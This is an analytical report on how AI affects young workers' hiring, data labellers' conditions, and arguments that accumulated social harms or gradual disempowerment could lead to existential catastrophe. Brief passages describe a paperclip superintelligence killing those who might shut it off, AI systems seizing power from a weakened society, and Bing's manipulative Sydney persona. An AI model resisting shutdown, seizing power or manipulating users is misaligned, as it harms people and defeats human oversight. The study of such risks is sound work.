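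The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, whether or not those jobs are exposed to AI. Base salaries also differ little by exposure, but the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

The most direct evidence that AI is responsible comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users tend to hand tasks over, but not in those where they mostly collaborate. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations with more collaborative use.

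There is also good reason not to attribute the whole 19% to AI. Exposed occupations tend to require a degree, so something else that affected graduates could explain part of it. For instance, employers might have become warier of recent graduates if the pandemic damaged their education. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. But this adjustment could also remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is particularly good at the formal knowledge that universities teach.

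Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline afterwards was likely. But the relative position of young workers in those occupations had already returned to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022, and it has since fallen about 17 points further.

ADP's customers may not represent the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP sample but 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the survey's margin of error included zero. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ mainly for education, health and public administration. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) finds a similar pattern in government records that link employers to employees, with employment of 22- to 24-year-olds falling by 12% over ten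 quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state.

### Could remote work be the cause?

Remote work spread shortly before generative AI, and in many of the same occupations. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between how exposed an occupation is to AI and how suitable it is for working from home. Financial analysts, for example, score high on both measures, while carpenters score low.

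Their explanation is that new employees need a lot of supervision and learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues. If everybody works from home, new employees take up more of their managers' time and improve more slowly, so hiring them becomes a worse investment.

Lambert and Schindler test this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Considered separately, AI exposure and remote work each predict a fall in the share of hires going to junior workers. An increase of two standard deviations in either measure, roughly the difference between carpenters and financial analysts, is associated with a fall of about 5 percentage points by 2025. When they include both measures, the remote-work effect remains but the AI effect mostly disappears. They also find that junior hiring fell more at firms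 that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 than at similar firms that did not.

The timing also gives reason to doubt that AI caused the decline in junior hiring. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming points out that the decline started in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that remote work, rather than AI, explained the rise in unemployment among young graduates, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026). The economist Joshua Mask found that new workers earn less in occupations suited to remote work, with no consistent pay penalty in those exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026).

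Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce Lambert and Schindler's result in the ADP data. Adjusting for remote work reduced their gap only from 18 points to 15. They also found slower growth for young workers in exposed jobs that people rarely do from home, such as receptionist and bank teller. Remote work can't easily explain those cases, although banks were replacing tellers with older software long before ChatGPT.

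Because the two measures are so closely related, the result depends heavily on the data and on the few occupations where the measures differ. Lambert and Schindler use online CVs and infer seniority from a person's position and work history, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payrolls and age. Lambert and Schindler's simulations suggest that only implausibly large errors in measuring AI exposure could produce their result by accident. But the two causes may also work together, since firms that adopted remote work seem to have been more likely to adopt generative AI later. If managers first moved junior work into shared documents and then gave those documents to a chatbot, attributing the effect to only one of these changes would make little sense.

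Lambert and Schindler report results on the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025. They explicitly do not rule out strong effects of AI on employment, and they claim less than some of the headlines about their work.

### Graduates in America and chatbot users in Denmark

Fairlie and Wu's working paper of September 2026, *The early impacts of AI on employment among recent college graduates*, finds no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent American graduates, as Rost and Stephany (2026) report in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* This doesn't necessarily contradict the payroll data. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café counts as employed, and one who has given up looking does not count as unemployed. But the finding does make it harder to believe that AI has left large numbers of graduates jobless.

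The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young people both with and without degrees. The institute infers from this that AI is probably not behind the weak labour market. That inference is reasonable for the labour market as a whole, but AI could still have made things worse in particular occupations.

All these studies estimate which jobs AI could affect, without data on which employers use it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) has that data, from a late 2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, teaching and software development, and the paper links the answers to official records of pay and hours. It compares users of AI chatbots with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared.

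Humlum and Vestergaard find that, by December 2024, chatbots had made no measurable difference to users' earnings or hours in Denmark. Their estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%, and are close to zero even for daily users and people who reported large productivity gains. Hiring and dismissals, including those of young workers, changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at other workplaces. Young people's employment did fall in Danish occupations exposed to AI, much as in America, but firms that adopted chatbots did not drive the decline.

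Their research does show change inside jobs. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as reviewing the software's output, compared with 8% where employers did not. 85% of users spent the time they saved on other work. Chatbot users were also more likely to have moved to a new occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. Those who moved may have gained from AI, but they are too few to raise average earnings. Chatbots also may not have caused their gains, since ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots and to change jobs.

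### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What it compares | Main result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young Americans in more and less exposed jobs | 19% gap by June 2026 | How much of the gap AI caused |
| Lambert and Schindler | Junior hiring by exposure to AI and remote work | Remote work predicts the fall better | Combined effects, and anything after 2025 |
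| Fairlie and Wu | Unemployment among recent American graduates | No significant relative rise | Worse jobs, or giving up the search |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish chatbot users and non-users | No average pay effect above 2% by 2024 | Effects on whole occupations, and later AI |

Much of the disagreement comes from which groups the studies compare. Suppose two accounting firms both expect software to do most bookkeeping within five years. One buys it now and the other waits, but neither wants to train new bookkeepers. Comparing the two firms would show no effect of AI on hiring, while comparing bookkeepers with electricians would show a large decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention anticipation as one reason comparing adopters with non-adopters can mislead. But if chatbots were directly replacing juniors in Denmark by 2024, the firms using chatbots should have cut junior hiring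 first, and they did not.

Evidence from other countries is similarly mixed. Rost and Stephany cite research on 110 economies that found job advertisements fell in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior positions than senior ones. A Swedish study found a decline among young workers. A German study found a small effect that could easily be due to chance, and gives the recession as the main explanation.

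Payroll data also miss freelancers, whose clients can stop paying for a task without dismissing anyone. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites an estimate that freelance postings in writing and programming fell by about 21%. A freelance translator may lose much of her income while the employment figures for salaried translators hardly change.

AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some American white-collar occupations, but nobody can yet reliably say how much of the decline is due to AI rather than remote work and a weak job market. The Danish result is stronger evidence against large early effects on people who already had jobs than against a gradual decline in entry-level hiring.

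### Novices gain most, but firms hire fewer of them

Experiments had suggested that beginners would gain the most. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their employer introduced software that suggested replies. Agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Beginners improved much more, while the best agents hardly became faster and gave slightly worse answers. Agents with the tool performed as well after two months in the job as agents without it did after more than six. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang found that professionals with access to ChatGPT finished writing tasks 40% faster and that the gap between weak and strong writers also narrowed.

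Weaker workers do not always benefit. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a business problem that GPT-4 handled badly. Those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Beginners are often least able to notice such mistakes.

The levelling result makes the fall in junior hiring more puzzling. Suppose a beginner earns 16 dollars an hour and solves two problems in that time, while an experienced agent earns 24 and solves three. The employer pays 8 dollars per problem for both. If AI makes the beginner 30% faster and does nothing for her colleague, the beginner's cost per problem falls to about 6 dollars and her colleague's stays at 8. The employer should now prefer beginners, even if it needs fewer people overall.

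If AI has reduced junior hiring anywhere, something else must therefore outweigh the levelling effect there. The most likely explanation is that the software now does beginners' tasks itself instead of just helping with them. An experienced worker can then supervise the software instead of beginners. The experiment could not measure this because a person answered every customer. It also measured how productive employees were rather than how many the firm would later want.

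Managers' plans partly support this explanation. Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in the summer of 2026 and asked them to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. Half read about standardised entry-level tasks, such as data maintenance, and half about entry-level tasks that required judgement. The second group was less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale, so the type of work mattered to managers, not only its junior level.

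The same managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced workers over the next two years, though by less than their hiring of juniors. Rost and Stephany therefore rejected their hypothesis that demand for experienced workers would rise. The survey recorded intentions rather than decisions, and it did not measure how many jobs each firm would cut.

Firms can also respond by doing more work with the same number of people, as *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) notes about junior bankers and accountants. An audit team that finishes its routine checks in half the time could check twice as many accounts, if clients will pay for the extra checks.

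If firms stop hiring beginners, they may later run short of experts, because people learn judgement partly by doing simple tasks. A single firm has little reason to prevent this, since competitors can hire away the beginners it pays to train.

### Who has access to AI

Workers can gain from AI only if they can use it. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that 24.7% of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in poorer ones. Anthropic's 2025 usage data show that countries with 1% higher income per person tend to have about 0.7% higher Claude use per person. Income explains only part of the difference between countries, since Microsoft's estimates put the United States at 28% and Singapore at 61%. Each company measures mainly its own products, so neither set of figures covers all AI use.

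Within a country, a worker's access to AI depends a lot on her employer. About 40% of the Danish workers whose employer did nothing to promote chatbots had used one at work, compared with 93% of those whose employer encouraged use, bought a company chatbot and offered training. In *The Unequal Adoption of ChatGPT Exacerbates Existing Inequalities among Workers* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard found that women were less likely to use ChatGPT than men in the same occupation, and that ChatGPT users already earned slightly more than their colleagues before it was released. The Danish records show no pay gain from AI so far, but if AI eventually raises pay, these differences could widen existing gaps.

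Wide access to AI doesn't protect beginners either, since a young programmer may have excellent tools and still find nobody willing to hire her. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped American states by how much their residents used Claude, using data released in February 2026. Employment of the young workers most exposed to AI fell by about 19% in the states with the highest use, and fell least in the states with the lowest use. But states with high use differ in many other ways, including how many technology firms they have.

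Workers in poorer countries could lose both from lacking access to AI and from other people's use of it. For example, a call-centre agent in Manila may have little access to AI and still lose her job because a client in Chicago uses it.

### The people who label the data

AI also creates jobs for data labellers, some of whom have to read and describe harmful text so that models can learn to avoid it. The journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in January 2023 that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers employed by the outsourcing company Sama for this. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Some read descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture all day, and several said the work had traumatised them.

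Sama replied that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax and had access to counselling. The pay was not unusual for Nairobi, where the minimum wage for a receptionist was about $1.52 an hour. Labelling may well be an improvement for someone without a job, but that does not justify the psychological harm or the small share of the contract price that reached the workers.

This is exploitation in Young's sense, but it can suddenly become marginalisation. In March 2024 Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, stopped operating in Kenya with very little notice. People who had depended on it lost their income and, because they had not been employees, had no claim to redundancy pay. Companies also increasingly want doctors, lawyers and programmers to assess their models' answers, and pay them far more than labellers. As with the clerks in the table, new tasks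 have appeared, but many of the people who lost the old ones cannot do them.

### Slower hiring or marginalisation?

The 19% gap compares young workers' employment in exposed jobs with their employment in other jobs, so it can widen even if nobody loses work. If there are 100 young people in each group and ten move from exposed jobs to the others, employment is then 90 in exposed jobs and 110 in the others. That is a gap of 18%, though everybody still has work. In the ADP sample, total employment among 22- to 25-year-olds did fall, by about 2%, while it grew in every older age group. Young people's gains in less exposed occupations made up for most, but not all, of their losses in more exposed ones.

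A move of this kind is an ordinary job change if the worker's new job is about as good as the one she would have had, but it is marginalisation if she never gets a realistic chance at useful, decently paid work. Payroll records can't distinguish between these outcomes because they count the jobs at each firm and don't follow people whom no firm hired. Someone missing from the data might be at university, working at a start-up that doesn't use ADP, or at home still applying for jobs.

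Past recessions are a partial guide. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first, and that the loss faded within ten years, largely because they moved to better employers. That may be harder now. Ahn and Carollo (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* that the chances of finding a job or switching to a new one have fallen more for Americans with high exposure to AI than for others. And while recessions end, an employer that has automated its entry-level work has no obvious reason to bring it back.

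The evidence so far suggests that AI has slowed entry into some occupations and changed existing jobs a good deal. It doesn't show that AI has marginalised a generation of workers. The case for marginalisation is stronger for some freelancers and data labellers, who lost income and had no employer obliged to help them, but researchers know much less about what happened to them afterwards.

None of these studies covers the systems released in late 2026. The Danish records end in December 2024, when most workers used chatbots to answer questions and draft text. Humlum and Vestergaard's result is therefore weak evidence about newer systems such as Claude, which now leads part of Anthropic's research.

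Better AI does not necessarily mean faster job losses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap for young workers at 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. It grew by a little over a third of a percentage point a month during that period, compared with almost half a point a month before it, even though the models improved a great deal. Employers may need years to reorganise their work around a new system, in which case the effects of the models they bought in 2026 will appear mainly in later data.

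## Could many smaller social harms add up to an existential catastrophe?

Smaller harms from AI could add up to an existential catastrophe if they weakened society faster than it could repair itself, until it could no longer recover from a shock. There is good evidence that AI harms people and that failures spread from one part of society to another, but much less that this process would become irreversible. Lost jobs play a smaller part in the best-known version of the argument than one might expect.

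### Two routes to catastrophe

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently cripples civilisation. The standard example is a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible, which takes over factories and power supplies and kills anyone who might switch it off. Under the accumulative hypothesis, a series of less severe disruptions gradually weakens society until an event triggers an irreversible collapse.

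Kasirzadeh is responding to Ord, who understands an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and excludes combinations of events that are bad only in total. They may disagree less than this suggests, because Ord is defining the catastrophe, not what leads up to it, and Kasirzadeh's hypothesis also ends with a triggering event. He could accept her whole account and call the final collapse the decisive event. But her hypothesis does give people a reason to look for danger in benefit systems and labour markets as well as in the laboratories that build the most capable AI.

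Vredenburgh interprets the distinction between decisive and accumulative risks as one about control. On this reading, a decisive risk comes from agents who could deliberately bring about the catastrophe, such as leaders with nuclear weapons. An accumulative catastrophe needs no such agent and, like the marginalisation Young described, could result from many people doing their jobs.

### From a disturbance to a collapse

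Kasirzadeh borrows her method from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. She traces how a disturbance, which may be as small as a bug in one AI model, spreads through connected systems, much as one power station's failure can bring down others on the same grid. She concentrates on the economy, politics and the military. For instance, automation can widen economic inequality, governments' funding decisions steer AI research, and military uses of AI affect both technology and relations between countries.

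Some effects then strengthen their own causes. When a government increases surveillance, citizens may resist, and the government may respond with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. Errors can also grow when one AI system relies on another's faulty output. Finally, society crosses a threshold beyond which a small push causes a large, sudden change, as when a glass shatters under increasing pressure.

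Harms that keep happening don't necessarily keep accumulating, because society also repairs damage. Suppose AI does 10 units of damage to society every year, while courts, voters and engineers repair a quarter of the existing damage. Damage then levels off at 40 units, where repairs equal new harm. If the damage also weakens the institutions that repair it, so that they fix only a tenth of it each year, it levels off at 100. Suppose also that all repair stops once damage exceeds 120. A shock that adds 60 units would then cause a permanent collapse if damage stood at 100, but society would survive it if damage stood at 40.

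The numbers are invented, but they show what the hypothesis requires. Damage has to reduce society's ability to repair it, and there has to be a level at which repair stops. Jedlička objects that people can organise against the process, which in these terms means the repair rate could also rise.

### The 2040 scenario

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

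By 2040 in this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Few new ones have replaced them, because AI systems do their own maintenance and even creative development. A universal basic income has fallen short because of political constraints and companies' resistance to the necessary taxes. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and criminals break into networks through household devices such as fridges.

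An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose power, unstable financial markets collapse, and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to restore order together, while AI errors disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh concludes that irreversible collapse is a real possibility, though not a certainty.

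### What lost jobs contribute

Mass unemployment is part of the background to this story. The attack would black out the same cities without it, and Kasirzadeh attributes the riots to the economic crash and failing services, not specifically to workers displaced by automation. She doesn't say how much milder the crisis would be if those jobs hadn't been lost.

A plausible reading is that exclusion has already used up people's savings and trust in government before the power fails. A household with savings might get through a month of chaos, but someone who depends on a government payment, as Ana does in the invented insurance town, is in trouble as soon as the payment system fails.

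*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues more directly that declining shared prosperity, impaired learning and unequal access to AI could fuel polarisation, with knock-on effects that end in catastrophe. But the precedent it offers is the Industrial Revolution, which brought decades of hardship and unrest, followed by much greater prosperity.

Drawing on books by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) explains in more detail how exclusion could weaken a state in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. When inequality rises, more people try to join the elite, both to avoid falling behind and to share its power. Some of those who fail try to overthrow the elite, with support from people whom inequality has alienated. The resulting conflict can include coup attempts, and it leaves the state less able to deal with other problems.

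If this is right, graduates who can't find a first professional job may have a political effect out of proportion to their number. The 19% employment gap for young Americans in exposed occupations would then be worrying even if most of them found other work. There is some evidence that inequality has this effect. Alesina and Perotti (1996), whom Bales cites, found more political instability in more unequal countries. But they studied inequality in general rather than AI, and even frequent coups in a country would fall far short of ending civilisation.

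### The polycrisis model

A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. In Bales's model, AI will cause several kinds of harm, these will interact to make the total much worse, and the result could be an existential catastrophe. He starts from a world in which no single actor dominates, people can still keep up with the pace of change, and no AI agent has unlimited ambitions, so the model doesn't begin with a superintelligence.

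Besides social unrest, Bales describes several ways AI harms could leave society less able to respond to other harms. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people can retreat to private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power have less reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is. These are reasons to expect the repair rate in the earlier example to fall, although Bales does not try to measure the effect.

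His claim about existential catastrophe is much harder to support. He suggests three ways it could happen, and calls all of them speculative. A few people, companies or countries could gain extreme power and keep it. People could hand over decisions to competing AI systems until they lost control, which closely resembles the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Or AI systems could seize power because a weakened society failed to stop them.

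None of these outcomes requires civilisation to collapse. A regime with autonomous weapons and mass surveillance can work to keep itself in power, so it is easier to explain why it would last than why a collapse would. But this is a different catastrophe from Kasirzadeh's, which involves failed states rather than an extremely strong one. Bales notices this tension and suggests that institutions might weaken first, which would let authoritarians take them over.

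He compares his approach to NASA's study of how a space mission could fail, which doesn't assume that it will. He therefore concentrates on interactions that make things worse, though he acknowledges that a dramatic AI accident might also prompt regulation that prevents other harms. He gives no probabilities. As an illustration, someone might think there is a 90% chance that AI causes several serious harms, a 50% chance that these then interact badly, and a 2% chance that the interaction ends in existential catastrophe, which gives an overall risk of 0.9%. Someone else could agree with nearly everything in this report so far but put the last figure at 0.2%, which would make the overall risk ten times lower.

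### Current AI as a risk factor

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) makes the more modest claim that social harms from AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe, even if they would not destroy civilisation by themselves. It uses Ord's concept of a risk factor, which is anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves humanity less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

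Existing or near-term AI could worsen known dangers in several ways, even without AGI. An AI arms race could increase tension between nuclear powers. Recommendation algorithms can spread falsehoods about vaccines, which would make a deadly pandemic harder to control. AI surveillance could help a repressive regime stay in power.

In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram of these routes, tension between states contributes to five of six sources of existential risk, while AI's effect on relations between states and citizens contributes only to the risk of a lasting repressive regime. They warn that conclusions drawn from such comparisons are "speculative at best". The diagram shows the number of routes, but not how much risk each adds.

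No route in the diagram runs through unemployment, low wages or wrongly denied benefits. Adding one would be easy, since it already shows political polarisation hampering responses to every kind of existential risk, and lost jobs might increase polarisation. But the added risk could be tiny. If nuclear war had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying humanity's potential this century, and unrest over lost jobs raised that chance by a tenth, the increase would be 1 in 10,000. That might still justify prevention, given the stakes, but most of the danger would come from the weapons.

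### Social media as a precedent

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) examines the beginning of the process, when harm builds up through ordinary use. A platform can check every post and still show someone a harmful sequence of them. Chatbots could create the same problem. If a man keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that his friends can't be trusted, each reply may be kind and reasonable, but together they may make it harder for him to consider another explanation. The paper uses the term "trajectory neglect" to mean underestimating such harms because safety tests concentrate on single answers, identifiable incidents and vivid catastrophes.

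Research on social media gives this argument some support. One cited study found that people who received approval for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it again. Another found that social media use was associated with better moods in some teenagers and worse moods in others, so an average can hide harm to some of them.

The evidence on chatbots is newer and mixed. In a three-week study, repeated conversations with a flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real social lives. A four-week trial assigned people to different types of chatbot use and found no significant effects from them. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling.

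Li and colleagues say that their comparison identifies mechanisms to investigate and does not prove that repeated AI use is harmful. Most of their discussion concerns personal judgement and privacy, not jobs, but they mention that institutions can reinforce a bias by repeatedly relying on similar AI recommendations, as the invented benefits office did.

Social media is less helpful as a precedent for collapse. Billions of people have used it for well over a decade, and whatever harm it has done, civilisation has survived.

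### Which links have evidence

| Link in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| AI already causes social harm | Documented cases, such as robodebt and the Dutch benefits affair |
| Small effects build up through feedback | Research on social media, and early, mixed results on chatbots |
| Failures spread between sectors | Blackouts, trading failures and Covid |
| Economic exclusion weakens the state | Research on inequality and instability in general |
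| Weakened institutions make other AI harms worse | Plausible mechanisms, with Covid as an analogy |
| Global society has a point of no return | Analogies with other systems, and the 2040 scenario |
| The collapse would be permanent | Argument and the 2040 scenario |

Evidence that some social harms can cause others does not show that they will keep doing so until they cause a catastrophe. In the Dutch benefits affair, for example, the damage was followed by some repair, as the government eventually resigned and promised compensation.

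### Does the final trigger do all the work?

In the earlier example, a shock of 60 units destroys a badly weakened society but not a healthier one. A shock of 130 would destroy even an undamaged society. The attack in Kasirzadeh's scenario looks more like the larger shock. A long blackout across three continents would cut off water, hospital equipment and electronic payments even in an equal society with full employment. If the attack alone is enough to cause the collapse, the scenario is a decisive catastrophe that doesn't depend on the earlier social harms. Whoever could launch such an attack would also have something like the centralised control that Vredenburgh associates with decisive risks.

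Kasirzadeh can reply that the attack resulted from accumulated harms, because security had been getting worse for years. She can add that a more resilient society would restore power and keep order before the blackout led to war. Both replies are reasonable, but the decline in security has little to do with marginalisation.

In her general statement of the hypothesis, a modest disturbance could be enough once society is fragile. A scenario triggered by an ordinary recession or a regional blackout would illustrate this better. If the same recession were survivable in a society where most people still had work and savings, the scenario would also show more clearly what exclusion contributes.

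### Why would the collapse be permanent?

One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation, and that Covid showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. This matters because when one society collapsed in the past, others survived, whereas a global collapse might leave nobody in a position to help.

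Covid is evidence that a crisis can spread, but not that its effects are permanent. The connections that spread the virus also helped distribute vaccines, and the world economy was growing again the following year. A collapse would be permanent only if something also prevented rebuilding. For instance, weapons could kill nearly everyone, or survivors could lose the knowledge or resources needed to rebuild. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes engineered pathogens and widening wars, but she does not explain how they would rule out recovery. As Greaves argues, a catastrophe can be existential without being certain to be permanent, but anyone who calls a collapse existential still has to show that recovery would be unlikely.

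### Can anyone measure the threshold in advance?

Kasirzadeh doesn't say where the threshold lies. She thinks setting one would require risk assessments, historical trends, expert judgement and continuous monitoring, and she leaves open which signs would warn that it was near. She anticipates the objection that the hypothesis is too complex to predict anything, and answers that complexity is an advantage because it reflects how AI affects society. This is a good reason to study how harms interact, but it doesn't make the hypothesis testable, because if ten years pass without a collapse, a supporter can still say that the threshold is ahead.

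Recovery times might provide a partial test. Scheffer and colleagues (2009), whom Kasirzadeh cites on tipping points, describe how some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a sudden change. The invented society does too. The effect of a small extra shock halves in about two and a half years when institutions repair a quarter of the damage each year, but takes about six and a half years to halve when they repair only a tenth.

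Researchers could track how long courts take to clear a backlog after an emergency, or how long dismissed workers take to find comparable jobs. If AI is making society more fragile, these times should lengthen after similar shocks. But slower recovery could have other causes, and it would not show how close society was to the threshold. Ecologists can study thresholds by comparing many lakes, including some that have already tipped. Researchers cannot make that comparison for global society, because there is only one and it has never collapsed.

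Kasirzadeh hopes computer simulations will help, but a programmer would have to decide how much unemployment increases unrest and how much unrest weakens a government. Without good data on both, those choices would largely determine whether the simulated society collapsed.

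## Could most people lose their influence without any machine rebelling?

Most people could lose their influence if firms and governments stopped needing them, even without a machine rebellion or the kind of collapse Kasirzadeh imagines. Kulveit and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment and think it could become permanent. No country has ever run without human work. The closest comparison is countries that rely on oil income, some of which treat their people terribly and some very well.

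### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, cultures and governments produce roughly what people want for two reasons. First, people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Second, these systems depend on people. A firm needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so neither can ignore people's interests for long. Kulveit and colleagues consider this dependence more important than the deliberate steering, and easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

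If AI takes over what people contribute, their deliberate methods of exerting influence also become less effective. A strike costs an employer nothing if software already does the work. AI may also be better than people at pursuing whatever an institution already rewards, such as keeping teenagers on an app for as long as possible. People as a whole could lose their influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

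In the economy, people would lose influence by losing wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and most consumers get their money from work. If labour's share of income falls far enough, firms have less reason to grow coffee for people and more reason to build data centres for other firms. A manager who disliked this would find it hard to resist, because a company that waits for a person to approve every investment may lose to one that lets software decide in seconds. The expectation of automation also encourages it, because students avoid professions they think machines will take over, and the resulting shortage of trained people gives employers another reason to automate.

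Kulveit and colleagues draw on evolutionary theory to explain culture. Harmful ideas can spread very well, but an idea that ruins its followers eventually has nobody left to spread it. The Shakers, a Christian sect that practised celibacy, had thousands of members in nineteenth-century America and now have almost none. If AI systems could write, recommend and repeat an ideology by themselves, it could spread without human believers.

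A small precedent is Sydney, a moody, manipulative personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations online, the posts ended up in later models' training data, and unrelated models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, and Sydney became famous only because people found it interesting enough to share.

Governments also have practical reasons to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive partly because they needed taxes, workers and soldiers. The invented insurance town shows how this could change. Suppose the town taxes wages at 20%. Its 1,000 claims handlers used to pay 6 million a year. The 100 who still have jobs pay 0.6 million, while the insurer pays the 29.7 million that Ana and the other former handlers receive.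 The town would now save money if the former handlers moved away, but it would go bankrupt without the insurer. The mayor therefore has a much stronger financial reason to listen to the insurer than to Ana, although she and the other former handlers still have 900 votes for now.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a relative and an absolute version of the loss in each area:

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
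|---|---|---|
| Economy | People are prosperous, but AI systems direct more and more of production | People struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks rich |
| Culture | Human art thrives in niches, while AI produces and selects most of what people see | AI-driven ideologies use people for ends that do not benefit them |
| State | Elections continue and services improve, but voters and politicians change little | The state treats its citizens as a security risk and governs by laws they can't understand |

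They compare a relative loss of cultural influence to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped many Indigenous artists produce more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures have little influence over the states they live in.

### Can one institution correct another?

People who lose influence in one area might use their influence in another to win it back. Voters could tax AI companies, for instance. But because institutions affect one another, a loss of influence in one area can also spread to others. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to influence legislation and public attitudes to smoking. An AI company with far larger profits could lobby against the tax, then spend the money it saved on more lobbying.

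Successful government support can also create a new dependence. The payments protect Ana's income, but the government she once helped finance is now her only source of money. If it also regulates AI-generated propaganda to protect her from manipulation, the same officials control both her income and much of what she reads.

MacInnes and colleagues (2024), whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argue that competition pushes states towards whatever form of government is most effective, whether or not it is good for people. If some countries gave up the benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the countries with the strongest economies might be those whose citizens had the least influence.

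These mechanisms are plausible, but tobacco is an awkward example of an irreversible one. Many governments eventually banned cigarette advertising and smoking in public buildings, despite the industry's money. But anti-smoking campaigners had votes, salaries and courts that listened to them, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will lose those advantages.

### The comparison with oil

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) think many governments would end up in the mayor's position. They compare it to that of a "rentier state", which gets most of its revenue from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people. Rulers of such a country have less reason to build good schools or reliable courts, because they can become rich without an educated population. In an earlier essay also called *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago credits Laine's *Capital, AGI, and human ambition*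 with the underlying claim that AI able to replace labour would give society less reason to care about people and further entrench those already in power.

Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Even a ruler with enormous oil fields needs soldiers and officials, and knows that the oil may run out. AI could replace those people, and it does not run out. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. These shares measure how exposed a country is to the problem, but not whether its people suffer, since Norway is one of the best places in the world to live.

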